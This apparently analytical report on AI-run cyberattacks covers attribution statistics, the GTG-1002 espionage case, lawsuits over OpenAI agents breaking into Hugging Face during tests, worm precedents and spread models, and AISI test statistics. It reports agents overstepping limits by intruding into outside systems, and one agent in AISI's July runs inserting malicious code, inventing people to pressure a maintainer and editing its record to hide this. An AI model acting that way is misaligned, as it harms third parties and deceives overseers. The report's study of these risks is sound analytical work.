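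45 ÷ (45 + 95) ≈ 32%.

The table shows what happens when one figure changes at a time.

| Share of intrusions run by AI | Sign appears in AI-run intrusions | Sign appears in human-run intrusions | Chance that the sign means AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 10% | 32% |
| 5% | 100% | 10% | 34% |
| 5% | 90% | 1% | 83% |
| 30% | 90% | 10% | 79% |

Cutting false alarms to 1% helps far more than finding the sign in every AI attack, which makes little difference. This was Axelsson's main point about detectors. The last row shows that the same sign becomes more reliable as AI attacks become more common.

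Investigators can also look for a second sign. If it has the same error rates as the first and is independent of it, finding both raises the chance to 81%. But signs such as tidy formatting and help menus often occur together because both come from the same style of programming. If the second sign always accompanied the first, finding it would not raise the chance any further.

False alarms also distort estimates of how common AI attacks are. In the example, the sign appears in 14% of intrusions, nearly three times the true share of 5%. An analyst who knew the error rates could correct for this:

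true share = (0.14 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05.

Investigators seldom know these rates. To measure them, they would need a large set of intrusions in which they already knew whether an AI was acting. The rates would also change if attackers told their agents to work slowly and write untidy code, or if people imitated an agent's habits to avoid blame. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, expects that for every zero-day his team can trace to AI there are "probably many more", which suggests that investigators already miss some cases.

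### The attribution of GTG-1002

A provider has more direct evidence than such signs. When GTG-1002 used Claude for espionage in September 2025, Anthropic could see what the operators typed and what Claude replied. Anthropic could also see much of what happened on the victims' networks, because a scaffold sends the result of each action back to the model. This gave Anthropic very strong evidence on the first two questions.

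The third question was harder to answer. Providers may also hold payment details, network addresses and times of use, but a capable spy can falsify or disguise all of these.

In November 2025, Anthropic said it had high confidence that GTG-1002 was a Chinese state-sponsored group. Its public report described the campaign's stages and how much of the work Claude did, but didn't give the evidence for the link to China. Critics, including the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are details, such as server addresses and the digital fingerprints of files, that other organisations can search for in their own records.

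Organisations that Anthropic didn't know about could have used the missing indicators to check whether they were victims. Other security companies could have compared the attackers' servers with those of known Chinese groups. Similar evidence exposed the real attackers behind Olympic Destroyer.

Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding the indicators. Publishing indicators can show attackers how a provider caught them, and the group relied heavily on open-source tools that many other people use. But without the evidence, outsiders can't judge whether it rules out every reasonable alternative, as US intelligence agencies require for high confidence.

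The campaign was later mapped to 30 ATT&CK techniques, but a list of techniques is weak evidence of who used them. The published evidence is therefore much stronger for the claim that an AI agent did most of the work than for the claim that the agent worked for China.

### Why provider records may cover fewer attacks

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* argues that provider logs are the clearest evidence of how attackers use AI, but may become less useful. Attackers will probably leave commercial models if open-weight ones become similarly cost-effective, if safeguards become too restrictive, or if most attacks don't need the strongest models. Attackers who stay can divide the work among several providers, so each sees only part of the attack. They can also use stolen access, so the records point to the wrong customer.

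Providers also decide what to publish. A company may improve its reputation by announcing that it caught foreign spies, but not by announcing that its own AI agents broke into a government website. The published cases are therefore a poor sample of the cases providers know about.

Evidence from victims could also become scarcer as AI models get better at hiding their traces. Victims report only about 15% of cybercrime to law enforcement, according to a US Department of Justice figure cited in the same essay, and many investigations aren't thorough enough to establish whether an AI was involved.

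This decline isn't certain, because attackers will have reason to keep using commercial models as long as those models are clearly better at some tasks. The essay also recommends decoys and a public exchange in which providers, cloud companies and others would combine their data. Such an exchange might have helped in July, when Hugging Face and OpenAI held matching evidence for days without knowing it. But OpenAI would have had to notice that its agents' activity was worth submitting.

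### When a state is responsible

Even if Anthropic is right that GTG-1002 is a Chinese state-sponsored group, China isn't necessarily legally responsible for its actions. The usual starting point is a set of articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. Under Article 4, a state is responsible for the actions of its own organs, such as its army or an intelligence agency. Under Article 8, it is responsible for private people's actions only if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control.

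Courts have disagreed about how much control a state must have over a group to be responsible for the group's acts. In 1986, the International Court of Justice held that the United States wasn't responsible for abuses by the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, although it had financed, trained and equipped them. The court required "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. In 1999, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test for organised armed groups, under which a state's overall control of the group could be enough. The International Court of Justice rejected that test for state responsibility in 2007.

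If Chinese intelligence officers ran GTG-1002's AI agents, the attack was an act of the Chinese state. If a contractor ran them, investigators would need evidence that officials ordered or controlled the campaign. Showing that officials paid for the contractor's Claude accounts probably wouldn't be enough under the stricter legal test for state control.

Article 8 refers to "a person or group of persons", and an AI agent is neither. This causes little difficulty when officials tell an agent to attack a particular target, because the agent is their tool. Responsibility is harder to assign when officials send an agent against one ministry and it also breaks into a hospital. Article 7 makes a state responsible for officials who exceed their orders while acting in their official capacity. A victim could argue that releasing the agent was an official act and that the state should answer for everything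 the agent did, but no international court has decided such a case.

In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) imagines that the model had come from a Chinese company and concludes that an international crisis would have followed. Legally, China would have been no more responsible for a private company's accident than the United States was for OpenAI's. But officials in Washington might not have believed it was an accident, especially during the days when nobody knew who ran the agents.

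A government also has a duty not to knowingly let its territory be used to harm other states, although states disagree about how far this applies to computer networks. The duty would have been hard to invoke in July, since even OpenAI didn't know about the attack until a week after it ended.

### When a company is liable for its agents

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, was written with human intruders in mind. The American law firm Alston & Bird (2026) considers it clear that a person who knowingly broke into Hugging Face this way would have committed a crime. But Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* explains that the law requires intent and that nobody at OpenAI intended the attack.

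Schneier asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI, and compares the case to the Morris worm of 1988, which was also an experiment that escaped. A US court convicted the worm's author, Robert Morris, and an appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove only that he meant to enter the computers without permission, not that he meant to damage them. The precedent is less helpful to a prosecutor in OpenAI's case because Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI tried to keep its agents off the internet.

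British law may have a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* questions whether the Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers someone who negligently or recklessly releases a system that can cause such harm.

Under California Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI can't defend a civil case by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still present evidence about causation or whether the harm was foreseeable.

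Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit group, sued OpenAI on September 29. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST accuses OpenAI of "knowingly and without permission" accessing Hugging Face's computers or causing others to access them, which California's hacking law forbids. LASST wants a court order against further intrusions but is not seeking damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

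The word "knowingly" is likely to be a central difficulty for LASST. Section 1714.46 stops OpenAI from blaming its agents, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI knew what they were doing. LASST can point out that OpenAI staff had seen forbidden internet access in May and evidence of a serious internal compromise on July 5, and that the company restarted its tests two days later. OpenAI can reply that knowing about a risk isn't the same as knowing that agents were breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI also maintains in its technical report that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand the importance of the agents' messages.

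LASST must also show that it was itself injured, although nobody hacked it. It argues that its staff lost dozens of hours explaining the incident to regulators and the public. Hugging Face would have been a more natural plaintiff, but California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that the company had indicated it wouldn't take legal action.

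California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a separate suit on November 16. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, he accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, partly through misleading statements about safety, and of creating a public nuisance. For the nuisance claim, he argues that the danger of unsafe testing outweighs its value to society. That claim depends more on how OpenAI ran its tests and less on what it knew during the attack.

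The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI should have seen the attack coming. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta calls the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety, whereas OpenAI's technical report describes the agents' actions as an unintended byproduct of their attempts to solve the test. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It also says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) points out that Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had entered three organisations' systems during tests. That disclosure gives OpenAI's response some support, but it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI took too few precautions.

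The state wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so the total would depend heavily on what counts as a violation. For the two named defendants combined, 80 incidents would cost $400,000, while the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed would cost $88 million if each counted as a violation.

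As of November 17, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke California law. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho notes that discovery in the state's case, when each side has to hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of the incident. Myrow adds that this depends on the two sides not settling before trial.

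## Worms, leaked exploits and other precedents

People who want to predict what autonomous AI attackers will do also often cite the Morris worm and later attacks such as Stuxnet and NotPetya as precedents. All three were worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another.

A past attack helps predict a future one if the two share the features that determine the outcome in question. How fast an attack can spread depends on whether it copies itself and how quickly each copy finds a new victim. Whether it harms bystanders depends more on whether it selects its targets and whether anyone can stop it.

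| Case | Spreads by itself | Adapts | Selects targets | Can be recalled | Skilled people needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm (1988) | Yes | No, four fixed methods | No | No | One, to write it |
| Slammer (2003) | Yes | No | No | No | Modest skill, to write it |
| Stuxnet (found in 2010) | Yes | No | For damage, not for infection | Partly, through an expiry date | An expert team |
| WannaCry (2017) | Yes | No | No | Only by luck | A state-linked group |
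| NotPetya (2017) | Yes | Barely | Only at the start | No | A military hacking unit |
| Hugging Face agents (2026) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, by ending the runs | None during the attack |

None of the worms could make a new plan, and the Hugging Face agents didn't copy themselves onto their victims' machines. The worms are therefore better evidence about how fast an attack can spread and how it affects bystanders than about how an attacker that chooses its next step would behave.

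### The Morris worm and the "10% of the internet"

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released his worm in November 1988 to show how weak network security was. The Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), lists four ways the worm could break into a computer: flaws in two common programs, password guessing, and a feature that let users of one computer log in to another without a password.

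Morris wanted the worm to go unnoticed, so he had it check whether a computer already had a copy. Administrators could have blocked the worm by making their computers falsely answer yes, so he had it copy itself anyway after every seventh yes. He underestimated how often copies would check the same computer, and the duplicates piled up and crashed many machines. Morris and a friend sent anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

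As with the Morris worm, nobody wanted the damage at Hugging Face, but most of what went wrong with the worm came from one badly chosen number in a fixed program.

The often-cited figure that the worm infected 10% of the internet, or about 6,000 computers, appears to be a rough estimate. GAO (1989), the US Congress's auditor, found that nobody had made an official count. According to GAO, the figure reportedly came from taking an estimate that 10% of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) were infected and applying it to the whole network. Graham (2005), in *The Submarine*, says he was there when someone guessed that the internet had about 60,000 computers and that the worm might have infected 10% of them.

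The two accounts disagree about where the 10% came from, but in both, it was assumed and the 6,000 was calculated from it. Dividing 6,000 by 60,000 therefore only recovers the assumption. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network estimated 1,000 to 3,000 infections, or about 2–5% of 60,000. The actual number can't be determined now because people removed the worm by restarting the computers, which Graham points out destroyed all traces of it.

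### Slammer and the logistic model

The Slammer worm spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database software on January 25, 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 in all. Its traffic overloaded networks, which led to cancelled flights and cash machine outages, even though the worm contained no code meant to do damage.

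Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, had already used a simple model to describe Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001. If *a* is the share of vulnerable computers that the worm has infected, the model is

da/dt = K × a × (1 − a),

where K is the number of new victims that each infected computer finds per hour at the start. Early on, *a* is small and 1 − a is close to 1, so the number of infections grows exponentially. Later, most attempts reach computers that already have the worm. Growth slows and then stops, because the worm uses one flaw and only a fixed number of computers, N, have it. This S-shaped pattern is called logistic growth.

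For a worm that tries addresses at random,

K = s × N ÷ A,

where s is the number of addresses each copy tries per unit of time and A is the number of possible addresses, about 4.3 billion. Slammer's copies tried about 4,000 addresses a second on average. With 75,000 vulnerable computers, each copy would find about 0.07 new victims a second, and the number of infections would double every 10 seconds or so. That is close to the measured 8.5 seconds, and since 75,000 is a minimum, a somewhat larger N would explain the difference.

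Patching slows a worm by reducing the number of vulnerable machines. Each server infected with Code Red infected about 1.8 others per hour on July 19, 2001, but only about 0.7 per hour when the worm resumed spreading on August 1. The worm's code was the same, so administrators had probably fixed around 60% of the vulnerable servers in between.

The basic model leaves out how people respond to an outbreak and how the worm affects the network. Zou, Gong and Towsley add both in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, because internet providers and users took countermeasures against Code Red and the worm's traffic caused congestion. Slammer's spread also slowed after about three minutes because the worm had used up the available bandwidth.

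Many sites blocked the Slammer worm's traffic within an hour, but Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that it had infected almost every vulnerable computer long before the first of these blocks. They concluded that defences against such worms have to be automatic. They also warned that less popular software was now at greater risk, since a worm this fast could find 20,000 scattered computers in under an hour. Slammer's victims could have installed Microsoft's patch, though, which had been available for about six months.

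### An attacker that can switch flaws

An attacker that can switch flaws changes N. This is easier to see if the model counts infected computers, I, instead of their share:

dI/dt = (s ÷ A) × I × (N − I).

For Slammer, N was the number of computers with one particular flaw. For an AI agent, N would include every reachable computer with at least one flaw the agent can use. If the agent found new flaws during the attack, N would rise, and an attack that had almost stopped could start growing again.

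Suppose each flaw is present on 2% of computers, independently of the others. An attacker who can exploit one flaw can reach 2% of computers, an attacker who can exploit ten can reach about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and an attacker who can exploit a hundred can reach about 87%. The real increase would be smaller, because organisations that leave one flaw unpatched tend to leave others unpatched too.

A larger number of vulnerable computers, N, doesn't necessarily make the attack spread faster. If testing each computer for ten flaws instead of one takes ten times as long, the scanning rate s falls to a tenth while N becomes about nine times as large. The initial growth rate K hardly changes, so the attack starts at about the same speed but eventually reaches about nine times as many victims.

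Worms were already spreading by several methods in 2001. Staniford and colleagues describe Nimda, which appeared that September and used at least five, including backdoors left by another worm and emails that passed through firewalls. But Nimda's creator had to choose its methods in advance. Staniford and colleagues also expected worms that their creators could update after release to attack new flaws. An AI agent might add such attacks without waiting for a person.

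An agent still can't break into a computer it can't reach, and administrators keep patching while it works. Computing power may limit the attack even more. The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long, so every computer it infected could immediately attack others at full strength, but most computers an AI agent broke into couldn't run a large model.

If all the agents run on the attacker's own hardware, new victims add nothing to the attack, so the number of victims grows linearly instead of exponentially. A thousand agents that each break into one computer an hour would need 75 hours to reach 75,000 computers, even if they never ran short of targets, while Slammer reached that many in minutes. Exponential growth would require the victims' computers to supply computing power or access to AI models, as the operators in Symantec's decoy case intended.

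### Stuxnet and NotPetya

Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. It travelled on USB sticks and through local networks, used four zero-days, and infected roughly 100,000 computers. Its destructive code ran only where it found the industrial equipment it was built to sabotage, so most of those computers suffered little harm. It was also programmed to stop spreading after a date in June 2012. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted responsibility.

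Selecting targets this carefully took a lot of preparation. Symantec estimated that five to ten core developers had spent about six months on Stuxnet, not counting the people who supported them. They also needed detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment. An AI agent might need less preparation if it could learn about a target after breaking in. Stuxnet is therefore good evidence that an automated attack can limit its damage to one target, but it is not a reliable basis for estimating how much labour an AI attacker would need to do the same.

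NotPetya caused far more damage to bystanders. On June 27, 2017, attackers released it through an update to M.E.Doc, tax accounting software that many companies in Ukraine used. US prosecutors later charged officers of GRU Unit 74455, which they also blamed for Olympic Destroyer. NotPetya looked like ransomware but destroyed data. It spread inside networks through software flaws and with passwords stolen from infected machines, so one unpatched computer could expose patched ones.

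Because the attackers chose M.E.Doc, most of the first victims were Ukrainian, but nothing in the program kept it in Ukraine. It spread abroad through the internal networks of multinational companies with Ukrainian offices. It hit the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drugmaker Merck and even Rosneft, a Russian state oil company. We don't know whether the attackers expected this or didn't care.

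The usual estimate of NotPetya's damage is $10 billion, from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser, confirmed to *Wired* in 2018. Merck, FedEx, Saint-Gobain and Maersk put their own losses at about $2 billion in total. The other $8 billion or so would have to come from many other victims, and outsiders can't check how the government added up those losses. The figure is useful as a rough indication of scale, but it is not a sum of audited losses. It also comes from the extreme end of a heavy-tailed distribution, so it is a poor estimate of what a typical attack costs.

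### How fast capabilities spread

NotPetya used more than one flaw, including the one targeted by EternalBlue, an exploit widely attributed to the US National Security Agency. The agency had reportedly used the exploit for more than five years. Microsoft patched the flaw on March 14, 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit on April 14. WannaCry, a ransomware worm built on EternalBlue, appeared 28 days later and infected more than 200,000 computers. NotPetya appeared 74 days after the leak.

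A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, soon stopped the spread of WannaCry by accident. Each copy of the worm tried to contact an unregistered web address and shut down if it got a response. Hutchins registered the address while studying the worm, and learned only afterwards that this had stopped it from spreading.

The best-known users of the leaked exploit were other states. The US and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya. The leak is therefore weak evidence for the common claim that state-grade capabilities soon reach amateurs. It does show that attackers with some skill can use a finished exploit within weeks, even when a patch exists.

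With AI models, a similar capability can spread without a leak, because another developer may build it independently and publish the model's weights. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking skills by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. In simulated attacks on whole networks, the gap was almost seven months, but AISI considers this result weaker evidence.

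Open-weight models were also cheaper to run. On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, at the developers' advertised prices.

WannaCry's developers took 28 days to turn a published exploit into an attack, while AISI's 4 to 7 months is the wait before anyone can download a model with a certain level of skill. An attacker who wants that skill without a provider watching has to wait for the model and then build a working attack. If building the attack also took 28 days, the total delay would be about 5 to 8 months.

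An open-weight model may also remain useful to attackers for longer than an exploit. Installing Microsoft's patch protected a computer against EternalBlue, but no single patch can protect against a model that finds new flaws. AISI notes that developers can't withdraw a model's parameters after publishing them, and that users can remove the safeguards. But a model is less ready to use than a finished exploit, because the attacker still needs a scaffold, computing power and a way into the target's system.

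The delay could grow again. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that AISI has recorded, and AISI says its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match them. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, then tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had announced as an open-weight model in July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 did better than GLM-5.2 at developing exploits for 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. But K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice on the target, which the best closed models achieved for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. K3 came out three months after the April models, so this result fits a delay of 4 to 7 months as well as a longer one.

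### Does automation favour attackers or defenders?

In 2016, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven automated systems found flaws in a set of programs, wrote exploits to use against each other and patched their own copies. The winner, Mayhem, then competed against human teams at the hacking conference DEF CON and finished last. The contest showed that one machine could both attack and defend. It did not show that a machine could do either on an ordinary company's network, because the programs ran on a simplified operating system made for the contest.

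The AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, used real open-source software in which the organisers had planted flaws. DARPA reported that the finalists' systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software. This is strong evidence that automation can help defenders, but the contest gave no points for breaking into anything, so it couldn't show whether automation helps attackers more.

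The systems in the second contest submitted patches in about 45 minutes on average, according to DARPA, but neither contest measured how long people take to install a patch. Even if AI systems wrote every patch instantly, most of the 43-day median delay in Verizon's data would probably remain.

Public exploit tools provide older evidence. In 1995, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that scanned networks for known weaknesses. No obvious wave of break-ins followed, though critics had expected one, and administrators could use the program to check their own systems. Metasploit, a free collection of exploits first released in 2003, has become a standard tool for both professional security testers and criminals.

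Published exploits have also helped attackers. Moore and colleagues found that Slammer's author had only decent programming skills and had borrowed much of the code from a published exploit. In 2012, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș of Symantec's research laboratory found that the number of attacks using a zero-day rose by a factor of up to 100,000 after the flaw became public. However, their figure counts attacks, not damage, and some of those attacks must have reached computers that were already safe, because disclosure usually comes with a patch.

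These cases suggest that automation helps whichever side can act on its results sooner, which depends partly on how quickly each defender can install fixes. A cloud company that finds a flaw in its own software may be able to fix all of its servers the same day, before attackers learn of it. A hospital that has to test each update on its medical equipment may still be exposed weeks after attackers have a working exploit.

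### Attacks that people forget

A list of famous attacks is a biased sample of past attacks. The first version of Code Red, which appeared on July 13, 2001, had a bug that made its copies on different computers try the same addresses in the same order, so it spread slowly and never infected many machines. Six days later, someone released a nearly identical version without the bug, and it infected more than 359,000 computers in a day. A list of famous worms would include only the second version.

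Disruptive attacks also become better known than quiet ones. Criminals were using EternalBlue to install Adylkuzz, a program that secretly mines cryptocurrency, before WannaCry appeared. The security company Proofpoint found this campaign only while investigating WannaCry, and traced it back to at least May 2, ten days before the worm's release. Counting only large, disruptive attacks therefore makes criminals seem slower to adopt leaked exploits than they are.

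Suppose that 95 of 100 worms infect 100 computers each and the other five infect 100,000 each. The average is about 5,100 infections per worm. Someone who had heard of only the five famous ones would estimate the average at 100,000, almost 20 times too high. Those five still account for 98% of all infections, so a planner preparing for the worst year should study them closely.

Even a biased sample can show that something is possible, because one case is enough. Slammer shows that a tiny program that can't adapt can spread faster than people can respond. Morris shows that an author can badly misjudge how a program will spread, and NotPetya shows that an attack aimed at one country can do much of its damage elsewhere. Slammer, WannaCry and NotPetya all hurt organisations that could have installed a patch weeks or months earlier. None of this requires AI, so an AI attacker that shared the relevant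 features could probably do the same.

The famous cases can't show how often a new offensive capability leads to a disaster. To estimate that, researchers would have to choose cases by a rule that ignores the outcome. They could, for example, list every exploit published in a given year for flaws that attackers can reach over the internet, and count how many led to a worm.

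## Estimating the risk of attacks with little or no record

Counting worms per exploit works because researchers have decades of data on both. The record of attacks that AI agents carried out on their own covers little more than a year and contains only a handful of cases. Even when no attacks have been recorded, an analyst who knows how many chances there were for one to occur can set an upper limit on how common they can be.

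### What a run of zeros shows

Suppose the insurer with 40 freight companies has seen no AI-run breach in three years, or 120 company-years. If each company had a chance p of such a breach each year, the chance of seeing none in n company-years would be (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper bound on p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With n = 120, the upper 95% bound is 2.5% per company per year, or one breach a year across the 40 companies. The insurer expected only 1.2 breaches of all kinds, so three clean years hardly limit how many of them AI agents could cause.

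The rule assumes that the company-years are alike and independent, and that the insurer would have recognised an AI-run breach. This last assumption is usually wrong. If investigators recognise only one such breach in five, the 120 company-years count as only about 24, and the bound rises to 12.5%. That bound is useless because the rate for breaches of every kind is only 3%.

A bound is also not a best estimate. For that, the insurer needs a starting belief, and a simple Bayesian update treats the belief as if it came from earlier cases. An insurer who starts with a rate of a events in m company-years, then sees k events in n more, arrives at

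(a + k) ÷ (m + n).

Suppose one insurer starts with an estimate of 1 event in 100 company-years and another starts with 5 in 100. After 120 company-years without an event, the first estimates 1 ÷ 220, or about 0.5%, and the second 5 ÷ 220, or about 2.3%. More years without an event would lower both estimates, but the second would always be five times the first. Observed events would shrink that ratio. If both insurers saw 12 breaches in 12,000 company-years, their estimates would be 0.11% and 0.14%.

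### Google's September and November reports

In September 2026, Google said it had seen no fully autonomous pipelines used against real targets. The more likely Google would have been to notice such a pipeline, the more its statement should have lowered estimates of the risk.

Suppose an analyst thought there was a 50% chance that criminals were already running such a pipeline, and that Google would have noticed it 40% of the time. Google's failure to see one lowers the analyst's estimate to

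(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 37.5%.

If Google would have noticed 90% of the time, the estimate falls to about 9%. The lower detection rate seems closer to the truth, because Google later found exploit_agent on a server that the operator had left exposed. An operator who secured the server might have gone unnoticed.

In November, Google reported that in the past quarter it had seen "for the first time" attackers automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws with no human in the loop. That quarter probably overlaps with September, so the system may already have been running when Google said it had seen none.

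The "first" covers three automated steps of an attack, which Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee lists in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*: finding the flaw, writing the exploit and using it to get into organisations. NDTV points out that the flaws weren't zero-days, because they already had patches.

The finding doesn't extend to a whole intrusion. The server held scripts for exploring a victim's network and guessing passwords, but they don't show that an AI agent decided when to use them. According to Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks*, Google's report distinguishes the observed activity from attacks that are autonomous at every stage. The reference to "the first fully autonomous cyberattack" in TechRadar's headline is therefore an overstatement.

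It is also a first only among attackers Google has identified. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had already carried out a longer attack without human direction, though no attacker had sent them.

One discovery raises the probability that such systems exist to nearly 100%, but it is weak evidence of how common they are. If discoveries arrive independently, one discovery in a quarter is compatible with a long-run average of about 0.03 to 5.6 per quarter. That range covers only the systems Google finds.

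In November 2025, Google reported the first malware it had identified that used a language model while running. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* presented the AI-built zero-day exploit of May 2026 as another first. These reports show that attackers are automating more of their work, but they can't be used as counts over time because each one concerns a different kind of event.

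### Tests with a known number of attempts

Controlled tests are the one source where the analyst knows exactly how many attempts there were. AISI built a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI published results for a newer checkpoint, meaning a later saved version of the same model, in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

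Ten attempts leave a wide range of possible success rates. One standard method, the Wilson interval, calculates the two ends as

[p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n),

where p is the observed share of successes, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Model | Range | Completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
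| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |

The rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If the two checkpoints were equally good and completed nine attempts between them, a split at least this uneven would occur about 37% of the time. But the newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calls the later version of Mythos Preview much stronger.

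Partial results are also useful because a count of completed attacks doesn't show whether a model that never finishes is getting closer. In the April tests, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

Later tests were harder. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* reports that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, AISI was using a third range, "Doing Life", which current models could not yet solve. In August, Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reported tests of 18 models on a live, defended network. Given a stolen employee login, Claude Mythos gained administrator-level control in every attempt.

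The strength of the evidence from success on "every attempt" depends on the number of attempts. Booz Allen, a US government contractor, says in its account of the method that it repeated each test, but not how many times. The reasoning behind the rule of three also works for an unbroken run of successes. Five successes in five attempts would put the lower 95% bound on the success rate at 55%, and thirty in thirty would put it at 90%.

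### AISI's July runs

The range results measure what a model can do when told to attack. In July 2026, AISI accidentally got evidence of what agents might do to people outside a test. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two ranges. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

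If the runs were independent, 10 of 122 would give a rate of about 8%, with an interval of 4.5% to 14%. This is an average across models, and their individual rates differed widely.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval or upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | Up to 7% (rule of three) |

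The 7% upper bound is for the five other models combined, so it doesn't show that any one of them is safe. If AISI divided the runs evenly among them, each model had about nine, and the upper bound for any one of them is about 28%.

The runs were probably not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Scientific American also reports that some agents left material others could reuse. AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity. If the 122 runs carried only as much information as 30 independent ones, the interval around 8% would widen to about 3–23%.

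AISI's setup may also have raised the rate. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. OpenAI says the prompt listed several systems as out of scope, but didn't tell the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet. The faulty prompts can't fully explain the behavior, because agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

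As a general rate, 8% is also biased upward. AISI reviewed these runs closely because an alarm had gone off during one of them, and batches in which something went wrong will have a higher rate than all batches taken together. AISI is now checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour. If it finds none, the overall rate will be lower than 8%, though many of the older tests used weaker models.

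### Counting incidents without counting tests

AI companies have disclosed other incidents from 2026, but their counts use different units.

| Incidents | Count | Needed to calculate a rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 1 intrusion, about 700 agents | Comparable runs of the same test |
| Anthropic's models during tests, disclosed in July | 3 organisations entered | Comparable tests with possible internet access |
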